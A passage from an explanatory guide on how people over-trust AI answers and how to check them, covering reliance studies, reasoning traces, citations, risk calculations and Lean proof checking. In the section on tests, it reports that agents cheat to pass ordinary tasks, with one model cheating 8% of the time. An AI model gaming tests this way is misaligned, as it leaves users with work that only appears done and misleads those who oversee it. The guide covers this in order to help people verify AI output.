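This is positive whenever $r$ is above 0.375. People could therefore gain on average from an assistant that was wrong more often than right, which helps explain why they keep following one. An average gain does not help someone whose one important question is among those the assistant gets wrong. Using the AI also raised people's confidence, even after errors.

### Practice, expertise and time pressure

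Repeated use doesn't teach people when to distrust a model unless they find out whether its answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

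When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to follow the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. An assistant told to win an argument is more insistent than an ordinary chatbot, so these rates may be higher than in everyday use.

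Wrong AI suggestions mislead experts less than novices, but the effect on experts is still large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were categories without supporting arguments, so a written answer might have more or less influence.

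Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong advice with or without time pressure, though time pressure changed how well they did overall. Payment and feedback on each question didn't stop this either. In the study by Jones and colleagues, feedback made a large difference, perhaps because each participant dealt with an assistant whose record was easy to learn. Users of a model that is usually right and occasionally wrong have much less to learn from.

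People can also fail to use correct output. Physicians in the NOHARM trial left out many of GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions. A check that only makes people more suspicious would worsen this problem, so any aid should be judged by whether it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Whether seeing the reasoning helps

A visible trace can make errors easy to find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions of about four steps to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. Some solutions contained one planted error, either a bad calculation or a false premise. With plain step-by-step traces, people picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the correct traces.

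People did worse with more elaborate formats. When the solution stated a plan and then carried it out, they found 57.1% of the errors and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the correct traces, although more of them named this format as their favourite than any other. When the solution broke the problem into smaller questions, they still found 90.5% of the errors, but false alarms rose to 20.8%. The exact ranking is uncertain because each format received at most 50 judgments and the researchers planted factual errors in only two of the six formats. None of the planted errors was an omission.

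Traces are less useful to readers who can't follow the subject. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose Indian engineering entrance exam problems that their participants, high school graduates, would mostly be unable to solve. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of which were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

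| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. That result is more favorable to traces than their conclusion, which is that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, while arguments for and against lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about seven points. With 25 people in each group, a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance.

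The effect of a trace also depended on how well people knew the problem. Among those who said they knew the answer, accuracy in judging the AI fell from 80.0% with no explanation to 63.6% with a trace. Among those who said they couldn't solve the problem, it rose from 46.7% to 58.9%. The subgroups are small, but a long trace may distract someone who already has a sound answer.

The tone of the reasoning also affects how many errors people report. Park and colleagues reworded the same explanations to sound hedged or confident, using phrases such as "might" or "without doubt". People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their stated trust hardly differed, so they probably didn't notice that the confident wording had made them less watchful.

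### Confidence, citations and warnings

A model can offset a misleadingly confident tone by stating how sure it is, but only if the stated confidence is accurate. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found that people accepted more wrong recommendations when the AI expressed high confidence, and rejected accurate ones when it expressed low confidence.

Showing uncertainty in finer detail doesn't necessarily help people catch errors. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at detecting errors. Marking it on relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

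Evidence on whether citations help is mixed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. But *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that citations raised trust even when they were random. Trust was lower among people who had checked the citations. They may have found that the citations didn't support the claims, though some may have been more doubtful to begin with.

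Checking also separated the groups in a preregistered experiment that Liao and Sundar (2026) reported in *Chat but Verify*. They had 477 people ask a chatbot a health question. The chatbot gave false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, in either a highly conversational style or a plainer one. People found the conversational version more credible.

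The researchers also gave participants one of four interfaces: no verification option, a small warning icon, a button they could click to verify the answer, or a button they had to click before going on. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that the icon alone did not change trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did. McVerry does not say how large these effects were. Every answer was false, so the experiment did not test whether the button would help people keep their trust in true answers.

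Stronger warnings may work better than an icon. In three experiments in a medical setting, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*) found that people adopted the AI's biases less when they were warned about AI errors and biases.

Access to a search engine isn't enough to make people catch a chatbot's errors. Yazan (2026) found that people kept relying on a chatbot when they could also search the web, and that whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, not on the answer itself. People who consulted other AI sources tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a search can fail to correct a mistake if the person doesn't know what to look for.

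### What a person checking an answer can do

Writing down a provisional answer before reading the model's gives the checker something to compare it with, but it offers little protection if that answer is a guess. All the participants in the study by Jones and colleagues answered first, and the always-wrong assistant still persuaded them about half the time when they got no feedback. The questions were so hard that students in a pilot got only 47% right when choosing between two options. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people had been very confident in their first answer.

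The provisional answer should therefore include a figure or reason that doesn't come from the model, such as last year's gas bill in the heating example. If the household used about the same amount of heat last year and paid £800, the model's £648 needs an explanation. If the answer is "I don't know", it is worth writing that down too, along with what fact would settle the question. Otherwise a fluent reply can make the question feel settled when it isn't.

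The next step is to decide what would count as an error. Lim and colleagues asked people to name the faulty step, and with plain traces people nearly always could. The doctors had a broader task, preparing replies to send, and most errors got through. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the instructions alone, but Park and colleagues saw a similar effect when AI models did the checking. The models detected 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt described the types of error, with false alarms at 20% in both cases. Park and colleagues didn't test the more detailed prompt on people.

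To check for omissions, a reviewer can turn each point on the list of what the answer should cover into a question, and ask "Does this reply say which symptoms mean the child should go to hospital today?" instead of "Is this reply safe?"

Finally, the checker should look up a few points in a source, choosing those that would change the decision if they were wrong. How doubtful a point sounds is a poor guide to whether it is wrong. Each check also provides the feedback that Jones and colleagues' participants needed to learn whom to trust. A doctor who looks up the dose in every fifth draft learns something about the accuracy of the model's doses, but nothing about its ability to recognise an emergency.

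## Planning a check and deciding whether to rely on the answer

Time spent rereading steps leaves less time to look for omissions. Someone deciding how to divide that time can first consider how much harm a bad answer would do, then estimate roughly how likely each kind of failure is, choose some checks and work out how much risk would remain after them. They can then decide whether to rely on the answer, check it further or get the work done another way.

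### A calculation with invented numbers

If an answer has 20 steps, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, the product rule gives a $0.98^{20}$, or 66.8%, chance that all 20 are right. If there is also a 25% chance that the answer leaves out something important, whether or not a step is wrong, the chance that the answer is sound, meaning free of both failures, is 0.668 × 0.75, or about 50%.

Checks reduce both risks. Let $n$ be the number of steps, $q$ the chance that a step is wrong and $c$ the share of wrong steps that somebody catches and fixes. Let $m$ be the chance of an important omission and $d$ the share of omissions that somebody finds and supplies. Then

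$$P(\text{sound}) = \big[1 - q(1-c)\big]^n \times \big[1 - m(1-d)\big]$$

| Check | All steps right | Nothing important missing | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 75% | 50% |
| Omissions only, finding 70% | 66.8% | 92.5% | 62% |
| Steps only, catching 80% | 92.3% | 75% | 69% |
| Steps only, catching all of them | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Both, at 80% and 70% | 92.3% | 92.5% | 85% |

Checking the steps can't raise the chance that this answer is free of both failures above 75%, because a quarter of such answers lack something important however good their steps are. This limit holds whether or not the two failures are independent. A second pass over the steps that caught 80% of the remaining errors would raise the chance only from 69% to 74%. Using that time to search for omissions would raise it to 85%.

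### Changing the assumptions

The catch rates in this example are generous. The doctors who edited AI-drafted replies caught about a third of the errors, and the better automated check of scribes' notes found 37% of the omissions. The table shows the results with those lower rates and with other changes to the example.

| Change to the example | Sound without checks | Sound after both checks |
|---|---|---|
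| None | 50% | 85% |
| 1% of steps wrong | 61% | 89% |
| 5% of steps wrong | 27% | 76% |
| 100 steps instead of 20 | 10% | 62% |
| Half of all answers have an omission | 33% | 78% |
| Checks catch a third of wrong steps and 37% of omissions | 50% | 64% |

The assumption that the two kinds of failure are independent is probably wrong, since a hard question is likely to cause both. The share of unchecked answers that are sound ranges from 42%, if the failures coincide as rarely as possible, to 67%, if they coincide as often as possible. After both checks the range is only 85% to 92%, so the assumption matters less.

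Bad corrections matter more. The formula assumes that nobody turns a right step into a wrong one, but verifiers can flag right steps as wrong, and people change them. If the checker wrongly changes one right step in 100, the chance of a sound answer after both checks falls from 85% to 70%. A flagged step therefore needs a second look before anyone changes it.

An answer may still be unsound when neither check finds a problem. With the original numbers and no false alarms, such an answer has an 84% chance of being sound.

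### Comparing the cost of checking with the expected loss

The value of a check depends on what it might prevent. Suppose that checking the 20 steps takes three hours and looking for omissions takes one, at £40 an hour. A specialist would do the whole job from scratch for £600 and get it right 97% of the time. If an unsound answer always causes the full loss, the expected total cost of each option is

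$$\text{cost of the work} + P(\text{unsound}) \times \text{loss}$$

| | Loss of £200 | Loss of £1,000 | Loss of £10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the answer unchecked | £100 | £499 | £4,993 |
| Check for omissions only | £116 | £422 | £3,865 |
| Check steps only | £182 | £428 | £3,198 |
| Check both | £189 | £306 | £1,623 |
| Pay the specialist | £606 | £630 | £900 |

At these prices, relying on the unchecked answer is cheapest when the possible loss is below about £340. Searching only for omissions is cheapest from there up to about £510, doing both checks up to about £3,800, and using the specialist above that. Checking only the steps is never cheapest, because it takes three times as long as searching for omissions but prevents less than twice as many failures.

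Averages like these are useful when a person can absorb the losses and the decision comes up often, but they are a poor guide when an error could mean a missed emergency or a deleted database. In those cases, it makes more sense to set the highest acceptable risk in advance and do the work another way if checks can't bring the risk down to that level. Even checks that caught 95% of wrong steps and 90% of omissions would leave the 20-step answer unsound 4% of the time, which may be well above the limit.

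### What to check first

A check starts with the problem statement, the assumptions and the inputs, because nearly everything else depends on them. If the household in the heating example is about to insulate its loft, it may need 9,000 kWh of heat a year instead of 12,000. Every figure in the model's answer would then need replacing, including any that somebody had already confirmed. Taking a minute first to compare the question the model answered with the decision the household faces could save that work.

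The next things to plan after the inputs are checkpoints, where the work stops until somebody has confirmed a result. The best place for a checkpoint is just before many later steps use the result. An agent also needs one before any action that is hard to undo, such as a payment or a deletion, even if nothing else depends on that action.

Checkpoints save a lot of work on long tasks. If a model has a 2% chance of error at each step, it will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 13% of the time. If someone checks only at the end and the model restarts after each failed run, it will write an average of 754 steps to get one flawless run. If a perfect check follows every ten steps and the model redoes only the failed block, the average is 122.

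### When a checked result can be reused

Real checks aren't perfect, and a mistake that gets past one becomes an input to everything after it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) works out how good the checks need to be. In the procedure it analyses, a model proposes a result for the next step and a checker accepts or rejects it. The model moves on once a result is accepted. After a rejection, it tries again from the last accepted result, and the procedure stops after $R$ rejections in a row.

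Let $\rho$ be the chance that the checker rejects an attempt, and $\alpha$ the share of accepted results that are wrong. If neither is any higher at a later step, the chance that the model completes all $N$ steps with only correct results is at least

$$\big[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\big]^N$$

Allowing more attempts shrinks $\rho^R$, the chance of running out of tries. It does nothing to $\alpha$, because every new attempt comes from the same model and faces the same checker. To guarantee success with probability $1-\delta$, the error rate among accepted results has to satisfy

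$$\alpha < 1 - (1-\delta)^{1/N}$$

A 95% chance of getting through 20 steps without an error requires fewer than about one in 390 accepted results to be wrong. For 100 steps, it requires fewer than one in 1,950.

The 20-step example doesn't meet that standard. If 2% of the model's attempts are wrong, and the checker passes every right result and a fifth of the wrong ones, then $\alpha$ is 0.004 ÷ 0.984, or 0.41%. The model would get through all 20 steps correctly about 92% of the time, however many retries it had. To reach 95%, the checker would have to catch about 87% of wrong results instead of 80%. These figures assume the worst case, in which no later step repairs a mistake the checker let through. They also assume that each retry is independent of the last, which may not hold if the model is given the reason it failed.

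More attempts can help a lot on some problems and not at all on others, and they only help someone who can tell which answer is right. In the paper's arithmetic tests, a small DeepSeek model got 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 right on its first attempt and 98% right at least once in 32 attempts. On multiplications of seven or more digits in the same base, it never succeeded in 32 attempts.

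Liu and colleagues also point out that checking an answer doesn't check the reasoning kept alongside it. If somebody has confirmed only that a bridge beam must carry 40 tonnes, the next stage can use that figure, but not a wind speed that appeared in the working. Dropping the working may reduce accuracy only slightly. When Liu and colleagues gave four DeepSeek models pairs of mathematics problems, the models solved 57.2% of the second problems after seeing only the answer to the first, and 58.3% after seeing the reasoning as well. With neither, they solved 36.2%. This is weak evidence about reuse, though, because the problems in each pair were unrelated, so the second never needed the first answer. The prompts also differed in their instructions.

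A bare answer can also leave out details that later work needs. OpenAI's product page *GPT-6 Astra* warns that compressing an agent's history can lose details such as why a fix failed. An experimental feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, lets the model keep notes and search the earlier text. A person can do much the same at a checkpoint by recording the result, its units, its assumptions, how it was confirmed, and what has already failed.

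### Checks that depend less on the model

A check is worth more when the model's own mistakes can't affect it. The table ranks five kinds of check by that standard alone.

| Check | What settles the matter | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program that checks logic | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Running code and tests | What the program does | Cases and requirements that no test covers |
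| Original source | A document or a set of data | Whether it is current, applies here and is the only relevant one |
| Independent recomputation | A second calculation by another route | Inputs and readings of the question that both share |
| A second model | Another model's judgment | Mistakes that both models make |

The most suitable check for a task may be well down the list. No proof checker can tell a household what its electricity costs.

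*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, normally by computer, against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Mathematicians could accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its release because Lean's kernel, the small program that everything else relies on, had checked every step.

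A kernel can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spate of such bugs in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. The usual protection is to run the same proof through independently written checkers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Breitner had just built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. It accepted the Riemann proof, as did the others. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems rest on only three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption hidden in the code.

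None of these programs could determine whether the theorem in the file was the Riemann hypothesis. People had to check that, and most of the work was already done. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before anyone had a proof. That statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library, where number theorists had vetted it. According to the Lean community blog, volunteers put it in a separate file after the release and used two independent tools to confirm that it matched the theorem in the proof. The statement was written independently of the proof it was used to check, like a list of points written before reading the answer.

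Even a one-line statement can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for any natural numbers with $n$ at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts the theorem as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any attempted proof.

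A sound formal proof of the wrong theorem is a greater danger to someone who only hears that the work "passed Lean". OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean hasn't confirmed the main result. Checking the statement can also be a large job. Xena describes a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

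Formal checking is becoming more accessible. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own papers. The same model can write both the original proof and the formal one without weakening the check, as long as a person reads the formal statement.

### What tests, sources and recomputation leave unchecked

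Most users will rely on something weaker than a proof. Running a program shows what it does on the inputs somebody tried, but gives little evidence about the rest. A program that fails on 3% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 100 randomly chosen tests. If the failures all involve one rare situation, such as a leap year or a customer with two accounts, ordinary tests may never reach them. Tests also can't reveal a missing feature that nobody thought to test for.

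An agent may also pass a test without doing the work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated 8.0% of the time on average across 25 scenarios. It makes sense to choose at least some tests before the work starts and keep them where the agent can't read or edit them.

Checking a cited source can show whether a quoted figure is right. But the source may be out of date or describe a different case, and a model can cite one side of a disagreement accurately and leave out the other. In the heating example, the supplier's price list would confirm the £0.25 tariff, but the reader would find the £0.18 tariff only by reading the rest of the list.

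Recomputing a result works best when it reuses as little of the original as possible. Someone who copies the model's 10,800 kWh into a spreadsheet and multiplies by £0.06 will get £648 again. Working from last year's gas bill gives a figure that doesn't depend on the model. If a bill isn't available, running the calculation backwards or making a rough estimate by another method at least avoids repeating the same steps. A program written by the same model may contain the same misreading of the question.

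### When two models make the same mistake

A second model is often the easiest check to arrange. Its agreement with the first is weaker evidence that an answer is correct if the two models often make the same mistakes.

Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only 1% of questions, and they would give the same wrong answer even less often. Now suppose the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes and otherwise errs on different questions. Both are then right on 85% of questions and wrong in the same way on 5%, so they agree on 90%. When they agree, the chance of error is 5 in 90, or 5.6%, so their agreement cuts the risk by less than half and is weaker evidence than it may seem.

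Adding more models, or more runs of one model, doesn't remove the errors they share. Liu and colleagues note that taking the most common answer can select a popular mistake. Switching to a different checker may not help either, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worst on errors in Gemini's proofs. The NOHARM teams did slightly better when models reviewed another model's work instead of their own, but the improvement was too small to justify skipping the other checks.

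How often two models make the same mistake may vary by subject, so a user who regularly relies on second opinions should measure this on their own work. They can collect past questions with known answers, pick out those the first model got wrong, and count how often the second makes the same mistake. Thirty such cases would give only a rough rate, but one good enough to tell 10% from 60%. To check a single answer, the user should give the second model the original question and documents but not the first model's reply. Disagreement is more useful than agreement because it means at least one answer is wrong and often shows where to look for the error.

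### Judgments with no outside check

Some answers can't be proved, tested by running code or looked up. A research manager choosing between two projects may not learn for years which was better, and may never find out what the rejected one would have produced.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a choice of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each set of proposals, first alone and then in pairs that discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and in each pair a researcher who felt strongly confident had rated one proposal at least two points above the other.

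Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested in August 2026, picked the researcher's choice 60% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest. Every other model was too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. The estimate for people was 77%, based on comparing the chosen answers with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion.

Baig and colleagues found two faults that a user can look for. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points. Anyone who asks a model to choose between two options should therefore ask again with the order reversed,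 and disregard the preference if it changes.

The researchers agreed 77% of the time only on pairs selected for clear differences. Before discussion, and counting judgments at every level of confidence, they agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion and strong confidence together raised this to 68%. The models had no discussion, so the comparison somewhat favours people. It also measures only agreement, and researchers can agree on a proposal that turns out badly. As a check, one expert's quick opinion may be little better than the model's, but two experts who judge separately and then compare reasons are more useful.

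Models do much better when they can use results to correct themselves. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models fixed problems in AI research and let them design one experiment after another, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human experts with less than half the computing (2.3 times the efficiency, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that AI agents beat 28 experienced researchers at reducing faults such as deception in other models, on problems where public tests showed which methods worked. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions.

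These studies measure different skills, so they don't prove that feedback alone explains the gap, but they do suggest looking for a way to test part of a judgment. A company that can't tell which of two strategies is better may be able to try both in one town for a month, after deciding how to measure success. If no trial is possible and a bad choice would do serious harm, the model can still supply options and objections, but people who know the field should make the choice.
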